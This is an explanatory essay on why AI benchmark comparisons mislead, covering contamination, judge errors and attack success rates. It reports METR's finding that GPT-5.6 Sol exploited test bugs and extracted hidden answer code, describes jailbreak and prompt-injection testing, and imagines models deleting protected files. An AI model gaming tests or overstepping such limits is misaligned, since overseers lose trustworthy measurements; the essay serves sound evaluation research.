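When both models could take several actions per step, Opus 4.7 scored about 5 points higher than GPT-5.5 on task completion and 0.6 points lower on partial credit. Neither gap is large for a benchmark of 108 tasks, where a single completion score has a standard error of nearly 4 points. Opus 4.7 may finish more tasks, but the two models seem to make about equal progress overall.

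Two models can rank differently on partial credit and completion because partial credit counts progress on every task, while the completion score counts only tasks finished in full. Suppose one model finishes 20 of 100 tasks and passes no checkpoints on the rest, while another passes 60% of the checkpoints on every task. The first leads by 20% to 0% on completion, but the second leads by 60% to 20% on partial credit. The completion score is more useful to someone who wants to hand over a task without checking the result. Partial credit is more useful to someone who plans to finish the work themselves, provided that the checkpoints reflect how much work remains.

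The last row of the table shows that the scoring rule can also change how much a harness seems to matter. When Opus 4.7 could take only one action per step, its completion score fell by more than 4 points, but its partial-credit score hardly changed.

Budgets can also favour one model over another. GPT-5.5 scored about the same with limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps, while Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps per task with one action per step. A limit of 150 would have cut many of those runs short. *OSWorld 2.0* therefore recommends GPT-5.5 for small token budgets and Claude Opus for users who want the most tasks completed regardless of cost.

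Other papers report OSWorld 2.0 scores under different conditions. *RSIAgent* (2026) uses an 82-task subset of a later release. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) uses all 108 tasks but replaces Claude Sonnet 4.6, the original judge and simulated user, with the same Qwen model that performs the tasks. A model judges only 11.5% of the total points, so a change of judge can't move the partial score by more than that. It could have a larger effect on the number of tasks counted as completed, because one wrong judgement can turn a success into a failure.

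*Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports that its largest model completed 21.2% of the tasks, slightly more than Opus 4.8, but scored slightly lower than Opus 4.8 on partial credit, at 53.3%. The gaps are small and separate teams ran the tests, so neither model has a clear lead.

### Would a person accept the result?

A person may reject work that passes automated tests. In a study by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, four people who maintain software in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 code changes written by AI. They rejected some for breaking other code or for poor quality. Because maintainers can be inconsistent, METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The reviewers approved 68% of these, and METR divided each AI model's approval rate by that figure. A model would therefore have an adjusted score of 50% if the reviewers approved 34% of its changes.

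Even after this adjustment, the AI models scored about 24 points lower on average than on SWE-bench's automated tests. If the drop were the same for every model, the ranking would not change, but the automated scores would still greatly overstate the share of usable code.

### Three time horizons for one model

How evaluators treat cheating can change a result even more. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model can complete half of the time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model often exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

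| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Each rule for scoring cheating makes a different assumption. Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could also have solved the task honestly. Leaving out the attempts makes the model look too capable if it cheats most on tasks it cannot otherwise solve, though it would be reasonable if cheating were unrelated to difficulty. In this case, leaving them out also removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting cheating as success treats finding a bug in the test as equal to doing the work.

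METR considers none of the three figures robust. The Decoder places Sol slightly below or far above Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of at least 16 hours, depending on the rule. Even the lower placement is uncertain, because the interval around 11.3 hours extends to 40 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, so there is little evidence about either model in this range.

Applying the same rule to every model does not solve the problem. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness, so the choice of rule affects Sol more than other models. METR also thinks the prompts and task wording can influence how often a model cheats.

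### Rewording the judge's instructions

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether the wording of a language model judge's instructions affects its scores. They had another model write four new versions of each existing judge prompt, and people checked that the task was still the same. They kept the judge's temperature near zero. With an unchanged prompt, the judge gave the same score about 90% of the time, so most of the larger differences between versions must have come from the wording.

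To test whether the prompt affects rankings, one study used a single judge to score four models with five versions of the prompt and 100 samples per task. On SQuAD v2, where the judge compares each answer with a reference answer, models changed rank in 43.3% of the comparisons between prompts. GPT-4o ranked from first to third depending on the prompt, and a Qwen model from first to last. Kendall's tau between the rankings averaged only 0.18, so two versions put about 41% of the pairs of models in opposite orders on average, ignoring ties. On one dialogue task, all five versions gave the same ranking.

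Rankings were least stable on a task with reference answers, which is surprising because judges' individual scores tended to be more consistent there than on dialogue. The four models may have been almost equally good at answering the questions, so that a few changed scores were enough to reorder them. The reported changes in rank do not show how large the gaps between the models' scores were.

The versions may also not have been perfectly equivalent. One asks whether a response is understandable, and another asks whether it is clear and easy to comprehend, which is arguably a higher standard. People who compared the prompts gave them an average of 76 out of 100 for requesting the same task. This does little to reduce the result's relevance, because an evaluator could reasonably have chosen either wording and would normally publish results from only one.

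Rankings can also stay nearly the same when the scoring method changes. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, scored 18 open models on 2,399 multiple-choice questions in two ways. One method counted the option letter that a model rated most likely as its answer, and the other counted the option text it rated most likely. They then used a statistical model to estimate each model's overall performance under each method. The two resulting rankings had a correlation of 0.98, and models moved by less than one place on average. However, the largest model had nearly 90 times as many parameters as the smallest, which makes much of the order easy to preserve, and models with similar performance could still change places.

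## Can earlier exposure to a test explain a higher score?

One model can score higher than another because its training included the benchmark's own items or similar tasks. Testing both models under identical conditions can't remove that advantage.

### Seeing the items and practising the task

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's items or answers. It can happen unintentionally, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, where many benchmarks are available.

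Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) introduced the term "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It means training a model on the format or skill that a benchmark requires, but not on the benchmark's items. For example, the developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their training text to look more like questions and answers. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mix of training data partly by checking which mixes led to good benchmark scores.

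Training a model on the test items themselves is like cheating on an exam, but a model can also prepare legitimately by practising on similar problems. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks for command-line work with 3,251 test items, including those of three versions of Terminal-Bench, to find identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. A check like this can keep the test items out of the training data, but the model still gets a lot of practice at the kind of task in Terminal-Bench.

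This practice is legitimate and often the whole purpose of training, since people want models that can do such tasks. But it confounds a comparison when one model has had more of it than another and readers interpret the gap in scores as a difference in general ability.

How much this matters depends on whether the skill is useful outside the test. A model that has practised mathematics problems is more useful to people who need such problems solved, while practice at choosing between options A, B, C and D mostly helps with multiple-choice tests.

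### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 open base models, which developers have not yet tuned to follow instructions, on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, when developers' reports began to mention training on the test task. Newer models often use more computing power, so the researchers estimated the gap at equal compute with the formula

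score = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is the compute used in training, c is the point at which models start to beat guessing, α is the gain per unit of log compute after that point, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of the newer models, which was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

They then fine-tuned every model, old and new, by training it a little further on the same data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the remaining gap was small and not statistically significant. The newer models' lead therefore seems to have come mainly from earlier training on similar questions.

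Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the older models and compared them with the originals. The copies outscored the originals by about as much as the newer models had, and this lead disappeared once both groups received the same further training.

In the second experiment, the researchers changed the format of the questions. Newer models had no significant lead on ARC and HellaSwag when the harness checked which answer text the model gave the highest probability. A large lead appeared when the same questions were rewritten in MMLU's format, with the four options listed. When the listed options were removed from MMLU, the newer models' lead there became small and insignificant. If the newer models had memorised MMLU's answers, we would expect at least part of their lead to survive the change of format and no new lead to appear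 on ARC. The experiment is weaker evidence about GSM8K, which is not multiple-choice, so contamination could have played a larger part there.

Equal practice also changed the rankings. Models moved by an average of 4.8 places out of 56 on MMLU and 7.7 on GSM8K, and one moved by 21. The Qwen 1.5 family looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia for the same compute before the adjustment, but none of the three had an evident advantage afterward.

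The newer models were still better for someone who used them for mathematics without further training, since that user got the benefit of the 19 points. The result concerns a different claim, that newer training methods produced more capable models from the same compute.

### Do benchmarks agree after equal practice?

If benchmarks rank models differently partly because the models have had unequal practice, giving them equal practice should make the rankings agree more. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, which first appeared in July 2025. They fine-tuned 61 open models separately on the training questions of each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. They then scored these models on the test questions and compared the rankings across benchmarks.

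Agreement increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The average Kendall's tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so the share of model pairs that two benchmarks ranked in opposite orders fell from about 24% to 12%, ignoring ties. For the two mathematics benchmarks, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84. NQ-Open, a question-answering benchmark, had been an outlier with an average tau of 0.23, which rose to 0.74.

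Fine-tuning could have produced this agreement artificially, for instance by making all the models good at the same narrow exercise. To check this, Zhang and colleagues ranked models by how well they predicted text written in 2025, after every model in the study had been released. For base models, this ranking before any fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings after it (0.78 on average). For models already tuned to follow instructions, the agreement was only 0.51, so the check is less reassuring for the kind of model that most people use.

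The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so part of the agreement probably reflects differences in size, and two models with similar scores might still swap ranks from one benchmark to the next.

Equal practice also changes what the test measures, because the score now reflects what a model can achieve after adaptation. That score is useful to a company that plans to fine-tune a model on its own documents, but a company that will use the model as it comes needs the ordinary score.

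### Small models trained on the test sets

Actual contamination can have a much larger effect. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained small models (under 250 million parameters) on the public test sets of HELM-lite, a suite of ten tests.

One of them, with 69 million parameters, scored 89.7% on MMLU after training on its test questions. The best score on HELM-lite's leaderboard at the time was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 80.9%. The small model scored below 3% on the nine tests it had not been trained on. When the researchers trained it on nine of the test sets, it beat the leaderboard's best score on all nine. The paper's text gives its score on the tenth, which was left out of training, as 6.8%, while its table gives 0% for OpenBookQA. That test has four options per question, so random guessing would score about 25%,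 and the model had evidently learned answers without learning to pick from the options given.

Hasan and colleagues chose this as a worst case. They trained the small model on the test data about 50 times, while a developer who contaminates a model by accident may include a benchmark once among trillions of words. The experiment shows that a leaderboard score alone can't rule out memorisation, but it doesn't measure how much memorisation contributes to real models' scores. It also suggests checking models on similar unseen tests, since a model that leads on public tests but scores far lower on unseen ones has probably memorised the answers.

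### Hungarian models tested on their developers' own data

A less obvious kind of exposure, between seeing the items and practising the task, occurs when the test and the training data come from the same source. In *Made in Hungary*, Osváth, Molnár and colleagues (2026) reviewed three projects to build Hungarian language models and found an example.

The developers of the OTP-1.5B and OTP-13B models made three benchmarks by hand. For two of them, they took documents from the models' own training corpus, using forum comments for a sentiment test and news articles for a topic classification test. They did not report whether they had kept the test documents out of training. Even if they had, training on text from the same sources, with similar style and subjects, would have given the models an advantage over rivals trained on other text. Osváth and colleagues could not measure this advantage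 because the OTP models are not available to outsiders.

A second project, ChatPULI, included 7,344 prompts from HuLU, a Hungarian benchmark, in its training data. Its developers disclosed this and attributed part of the model's improvement to it. When Osváth and colleagues retested ChatPULI on five other benchmarks translated into Hungarian, it did worse than its base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on four of them. But it beat Llama on most measures in OpenHuEval, another set of Hungarian tests, so the extra training does seem to have had some real benefits.

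Retesting the third project's model, Racka-4B, changed a comparison for a different reason. Its developers had reported an average of 45.4, against 45.3 for the Qwen model they built it on. When Osváth and colleagues let both models reason before answering, Qwen led by nearly 16 points. This change came from the testing conditions, whose effect is easily confused with that of exposure if nobody reruns the models.

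The reviewers work at the research centre that released the PULI models, so they are not fully independent of the field they criticise. But their criticism of ChatPULI is aimed at their own centre's work.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Exposure is harder to establish for leading commercial models because outsiders can't inspect their training data. SWE-bench Verified is an obvious candidate for exposure because its tasks and their human-written fixes come from popular public software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports two problems with the benchmark.

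OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID number. This is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the material. But OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model remembered, so we can't tell from these examples which model benefited most.

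Some of the tests also reject correct solutions. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 of the 500 tasks, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of those reviewed. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required specific implementation details, such as a function name that the task never mentions. In 18.8%, they checked for features missing from the task description.

OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because its o3 model had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Flawed tasks are likely to be common among tasks that a good model often fails, so the 59.4% share with serious flaws can't be extended to all of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI found serious flaws in about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, and there may be more among the tasks it did not examine.

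Faulty tests and earlier exposure make each other worse. If a test demands a function name that the task doesn't mention, a model that remembers the original fix can pass where an equally good programmer would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best published score had risen in the preceding six months (6 points).

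In one of them, GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that a later version of the software had introduced the parameter the tests required. A programmer who knew the software's history might have guessed the same, so this shows exposure to the project but not necessarily to the benchmark.

Earlier exposure might also help explain some later scores. If the 97.0% that Vals AI lists for Claude Opus 5 covers all 500 tasks, the model failed only 15 and so passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI judged flawed. It may have remembered the fixes or inferred the missing details from the surrounding code. OpenAI's reviewers may also have judged some tasks too harshly.

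### Private, new and reworded tests

A private test is the most direct protection against contamination. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)* describes an exam of 2,700 difficult questions. The organisers publish these questions but keep a further set private to check whether models do better on the public ones. A much lower score on the private set suggests earlier exposure to the public questions, provided both sets are equally hard.

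Outsiders can't check a private test's questions for errors, so they must trust the owner to have written them well. The questions may not stay private, because evaluators have to send them to a commercial model's servers to run the test. Good private tests are also expensive. For its GDPval test, OpenAI had professionals write tasks based on work in their own occupations and had trained reviewers grade the answers.

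Newly written tests help because a model can't have trained on items that didn't exist at the time, but they can have undiscovered faults and don't stay new for long. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified after finding fewer and milder signs of exposure. According to Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy*, a newsletter commentary, OpenAI withdrew this recommendation in July 2026 because about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were also broken. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* points out that models with web access can also find a test's items during the run. Even a test written after training ended can therefore leak.

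An easier check is to change the names and numbers in the test questions. If a model's score then falls, the model had probably memorised the originals. But the new versions may also be harder, and a model trained on paraphrases may answer both versions correctly. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites research showing that paraphrased test items can get past filters that search training data for matching text.

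None of these remedies corrects for unequal practice. A private multiple-choice test favours a model with more multiple-choice practice just as much as a public one does. Only giving the models equal training before the test addresses this, and that requires suitable training data, extra computing and permission to fine-tune the models. Many benchmarks no longer come with training questions, and some companies don't make fine-tuning easy.

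### Can the ranking be right when the scores are wrong?

Moritz Hardt, who worked on both studies of equal practice, believes that rankings are the most valuable product of benchmarks. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, he points to ImageNet, which dominated image recognition in the 2010s. Models' exact scores did not carry over to other datasets, but their order largely did. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that resembled ImageNet only in size, and the main ImageNet models ranked in the same order when trained on it from scratch.

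The argument works for exposure as long as all models benefit equally. Under identical conditions,

observed lead = lead without exposure + (A's gain from exposure − B's gain from exposure)

Suppose that model A scores 72 and model B scores 65, and that earlier exposure to the test added 10 points to each. Both scores are too high, but A's lead of 7 points is correct. If exposure added 10 points to A's score and only 2 to B's, A would have trailed without it, with 62 points to B's 63.

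ImageNet came close to the first case because researchers usually trained their models on the same images. Developers of language models choose their own training data, and the shifts of up to 21 places on GSM8K show that their models' preparation was far from equal. Hardt acknowledges in the essay that a worse model may have "simply crammed better for the test". According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he now thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed.

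The evidence therefore supports his claim only when the models have had the same practice. Giving open models equal practice makes their rankings much more consistent, although the rankings still disagree enough to matter when two models are close. Outsiders usually can't give the leading commercial models that practice. The SWE-bench audit shows that three of these models had seen some of the material, but not whether they gained similar amounts from it, so it gives no reason to trust their order on that benchmark more than their scores.

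## When can attack success rates be compared between models?

Evaluators often compare how safe models are by trying to make each one comply with a list of harmful goals, such as getting help with a phishing website. The attack success rate is the share of goals for which a judge (a person, a program or another model) decides that an attempt succeeded. One success shows that a model has a weakness, but ranking two models by their rates requires much more, and Chouldechova and colleagues argue that published comparisons often fall short.

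In their account, four choices determine what a rate estimates:

- the success criterion, which defines what counts as misbehaviour
- the range of harmful goals that the test list is meant to represent
- the conditions, such as the model's settings and what the attacker knows and can do
- the rule for combining several attempts at a goal into one result

Two rates are comparable if these choices define quantities that are worth comparing, and if each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity.

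Most papers report attack success rate as the share of goals reached, which, like pass@k, rises with the number of attempts allowed. The combining rule is easy to overlook because "attack success rate" suggests the share of attacks that succeed.

### The best of 392 responses against a single response

Chouldechova and colleagues take their main example from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who compared two ways of attacking Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. Their own method had a success rate of 0.89 and an established one had 0.31, so they concluded theirs was more effective. But they had collected 392 responses per goal for their own method (8 under each of 49 settings) and sent the most promising one to the judge, while they collected only one response per goal for the established method.

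If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%. The gap between 0.89 and 0.31 may therefore come mostly from the number of attempts. A fairer test would have given the established method 392 attempts as well.

When Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on 100 harmful requests, a single response succeeded about 20% of the time at all but the highest temperatures. The chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. The added randomness made some requests less likely to succeed but gave others a small chance where they had had none, and a small chance per attempt becomes a large one over 49 attempts. For the smaller 7B version of the model, the single-response success rate also rose with temperature.

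They also sent the 7B model another set of 160 requests, unaltered, 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. Chu and colleagues, who wrote these requests, had reported success rates of 31% for a single response from this model and 88% for the best of 17 attack methods, with about 50 attempts per request. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but repeating the unaltered requests seems to have worked nearly as well as the best attack.

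*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with 50 other requests. With one unaltered attempt per request, the attack success rate against Llama 2 7B was 0%. With 100 attempts, it was 50% with one judge and 100% with another. If one developer reported single attempts and a rival reported the best of 100, the same model could appear far less safe in the rival's table.

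### How judge errors create a gap between equal models

Even if both models get the same requests and number of attempts, the judge can make mistakes. Two rates describe how accurate it is: the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attempts that it counts as successes.

Suppose each goal gets one attempt and a share α of the attempts really succeed. The judge counts TPR × α of these correctly, and wrongly adds FPR × (1 − α) from the failures. So

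expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models have the same true rate of 0.5, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The expected rates are nevertheless 0.46 and 0.60. Only one pair of error terms fits each of these figures:

| | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | Expected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 80% | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46 |
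| Model B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60 |

Model B looks 14 points less safe because the judge labels its responses harmful more readily. This can happen even when the judge is equally accurate on both models, so a single accuracy figure for the judge is not enough to rule it out.

Evaluators who have measured the error terms can solve the equation for α:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

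This gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5 for A and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5 for B. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the correction to Rogan and Gladen in 1978. Evaluators estimate the error terms by comparing the judge's decisions with human labels on a sample of responses.

The correction also adds uncertainty. If people label 100 successes and 100 failures for each of the two models, sampling error in TPR and FPR alone gives the corrected gap a margin of error of about 13 points, nearly as large as the 14-point bias that the correction removes. A weak judge increases this uncertainty. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when TPR is close to FPR, because it divides by their difference.

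Estimating the error terms once and using them for every model saves labelling, but it works only if the judge has the same error rates on every model. In the example, averaging the two models' error terms gives a TPR of 0.83 and an FPR of 0.23. Correcting both models' attack success rates with these averages gives 0.38 for A and 0.62 for B, which widens the false gap from 14 points to 23.

### Low rates and repeated attempts

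False positives matter most when real successes are rare, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows for content moderation. Suppose two models have true attack success rates of 0.2% and 2%, and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.02 on both. The expected reported rates are 2.2% and 3.8%, so the judge's errors shrink a tenfold difference between the models to less than twofold.

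Repeated attempts give the judge more chances to be wrong. Suppose a model gives only harmless responses, and the judge wrongly flags each one with an independent probability of 2%. If each goal is attempted 50 times and a single flagged response counts as a success, the model's attack success rate would be about 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

A judge can also miss most of what it is supposed to catch. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that judges of AI agents that handle customer transactions caught only about a fifth of the defects. A reported rate of 0% from such a judge gives almost no information about the true rate, and no formula can correct it without human labels.

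### Do judges err differently on different models?

Several results suggest that judges' errors differ between models, as in the example of models A and B. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) in which two judges often mistook a safe habit of Claude 2.1 for compliance, an error that was rare on other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language model judge reversed the order, with 64% and 36%.

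Nguyen and colleagues mainly compared attack methods, but their results also allow a comparison of models. These are the success rates of one method, PAIR, on 50 goals:

| Judge | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 88% | 96% | 90% |
| Trained classifier | 60% | 44% | 34% |
| Language model with a scoring guide | 8% | 34% | 20% |

Llama 2 looks like the least safe of the three models when judged by the classifier and the safest when judged by the language model. With 50 goals, gaps of less than about 20 points could be due to chance, so the exact order under each judge is uncertain. But chance probably doesn't explain Llama 2's 26-point deficit to Qwen3 in the second row or its 26-point advantage over Vicuna in the third.

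The judges may also use different criteria for success. The list of phrases only detects whether the model refused, while the scoring guide measures whether the answer is specific and convincing. For another of the eight attack methods, the average success rate across the three models was 96.0% with the list and 2.7% with the guide. The researchers read Vicuna's 50 final responses and found that 31 merely restated the request, which avoided the refusal phrases without giving any help.

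Researchers need human labels to tell judges' errors from differences in definition. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four common judges with 6,642 human labels on responses from four open models. In a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, one judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to direct requests and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement between judges did not reliably indicate accuracy, since on some requests they were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong.

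The title overstates how bad judges are in ordinary use. People labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample leaves out most clear refusals, which are probably the easiest cases to judge. The finding that judges' accuracy varies from model to model is more useful here, because this variation can make equally vulnerable models appear to differ.

### Ten supposedly prohibited prompts

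Even a perfect judge can't make a test valid if its "harmful" requests are harmless. Chu and colleagues used 160 requests, ten in each of 16 categories of content that AI companies prohibit. They reported success rates above 80% for political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban.

Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political requests with the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. They concluded that complying would clearly violate the policy in one case, would clearly not violate it in two, and was borderline in the other seven.

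Many of the requests ask whether a model can do something prohibited but don't give it enough information to do it. One asks for help with posts to promote "my political campaign" but doesn't name the candidate or the issues. Llama 3 asked for details, which isn't a violation. The one clear violation was a request for advice on targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages, and Llama 3 refused it.

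One team made these judgements of ten requests, and another team might classify some of the borderline cases differently. If a judge counted every answer as a success, a model that refused only the one clear violation would have an attack success rate of 90%, and a model that refused all ten requests would have a rate of 0%. Yet the second model would have avoided at most seven more violations than the first, and possibly none. On such a list, the model with the lower rate may be the one that refuses harmless requests more often.

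Poorly matched requests also undermine comparisons between categories. A model may have a higher attack success rate for political content than for crime because the political requests were milder, and few test lists try to equalise difficulty across categories.

### What system cards report

Developers publish attack success rates in system cards, the reports on testing that accompany new models. To compare developers, a reader needs to know at least how many attempts the attacker had, whether the attacker could adapt to each model, and how accurately the judge scored each model's responses.

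The card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic published in July 2026, answers the question about attempts well. It compares models from several developers on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working, such as an email. The tests come from a shared suite that the security firm Gray Swan, two government institutes and several developers built together. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 fixed attacks. The chance that an attacker succeeds at least once was as follows:

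| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

The card also notes that Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards but tested rival models through their public services, which may include some. Any such safeguards could only have helped the rivals, so they don't explain Claude's lead. Anthropic warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is not directly comparable, because that model had been a target in the competition that supplied the attacks.

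The attacks in the shared suite are fixed, so they can't adapt to a model. Anthropic's card does include tests with adaptive attackers, but only for Claude models. Setting these beside the shared suite shows how much the difference can matter (all four models used extended thinking and had no extra safeguards):

| Model | Shared suite, 15 attempts | Coding scenarios broken, 200 attempts each | Browser scenarios broken, 10 attempts each |
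|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 13 of 40 | 11 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 8 of 40 | 71 of 129 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 23 of 40 | 81 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 7 of 40 | 9 of 129 |

Sonnet 5 has the highest attack success rate of the four models on the shared suite and the lowest in both adaptive tests. Its small advantage over Opus 5 in the adaptive tests could be due to chance, but chance can't explain its advantage over Mythos 5 in the browser test. The order of these four models, all from one developer, changes so much between tests that the shared suite is weak evidence of how GPT-5.6 Sol would compare with Claude under adaptive attack.

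An adaptive test can favour newer models too. In the coding test, the attacker practised on an earlier set of models before attacking the latest ones. If that set included Opus 4.8, part of the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 may come from the attacker's practice on the older model.

The card's section on prompt injection gives no judge error rates for any model. This matters less in the browser test, where a program checks whether the model carried out the injected instruction.

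Other developers' figures are harder to compare. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had a failure rate of about 0.05% when the user made the attack directly and 3.77% when the attack was hidden in other material. A reader who compared the 0.05% with Opus 5's 0.2% would conclude that Sol was the safer model, but the shared suite showed the opposite.

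OpenAI's models also rank differently in the two companies' tests. In OpenAI's tests of hidden attacks, Sol had the highest rate of the three GPT-5.6 variants, ahead of Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%). On the shared suite with 15 attempts, Sol had the lowest at 20.0%, compared with 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna.

Earlier cards also differed in what they disclosed. VentureBeat, a technology news site, found that Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 gave attack success rates for 1 to 200 attempts, while OpenAI and Google did not publish how success rates rose with the number of attempts for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Meta has reported that attack success fell from 17.6% to 1.75% on a public benchmark, but VentureBeat points out that this result measures Meta's separate protective software rather than a model.

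### What a shared test suite can settle

A shared suite uses the same goals, attacks, number of attempts and scoring rule for every model. This removes the kind of mismatch that produced rates of 0.89 and 0.31, so a sixfold or tenfold gap on such a suite is evidence that one model resists those attacks better.

Attack success rates can't be compared over time if the test suite changes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on an earlier Gray Swan suite, attackers given ten attempts succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 33.6% of cases. Anthropic has since retired that suite because its models were near the maximum score. The much lower rates in the 2026 card come from a different suite, so they do not measure how far Claude has improved.

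Using the same attacks on every model also doesn't test each one against an equally determined attacker. Gray Swan's suite contains attacks that worked on several of the models in its competition, and a model that responds differently from those models may resist these attacks but remain vulnerable to others. To estimate how well a model withstands a skilled attacker, evaluators may have to use different attacks on each model and put equal effort into each. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the general point with a test for toxic speech in Canada, which needs one definition of toxicity but different procedures in English and French.

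Judge errors remain a problem even when everything else is the same, particularly at the low rates the best models now reach. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 500, a model that had resisted every attack would have a measured one-attempt attack success rate of 0.2%, the same as Opus 5's.

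## Can a model look safer for reasons other than safer behaviour?

A model can have a low rate of harmful outcomes because it rarely tries to do harm or because it usually fails. Suppose that evaluators put two models in the same simulated office and count how often each one deletes protected files:

| | Attempts | Success per attempt | Observed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 50% | 20% | 10% |
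| Model Y | 20% | 90% | 18% |

The last column is the product of the other two:

harm rate = attempt rate × success rate per attempt

Model X looks safer by 8 points, although it tries two and a half times as often as Model Y. Someone running one of these models in this office next week needs the last column, which shows how much damage to expect. The attempt rate shows how well each model follows the restriction, which matters more to someone planning for a later version. If the next version of X still tried half of the time but succeeded as often as Y, it would do harm in 45% of cases. The success rate shows how often each model could do harm if an attacker made it try every time, which is 20% of cases for X and 90% for Y.

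These last two predictions are rough, because evaluators observe success only in the cases a model attempted. Y may have attempted only easy cases, so its 90% success rate could be too high for the others. A model may also skip tasks it can't do, in which case its low attempt rate wouldn't be evidence of restraint.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

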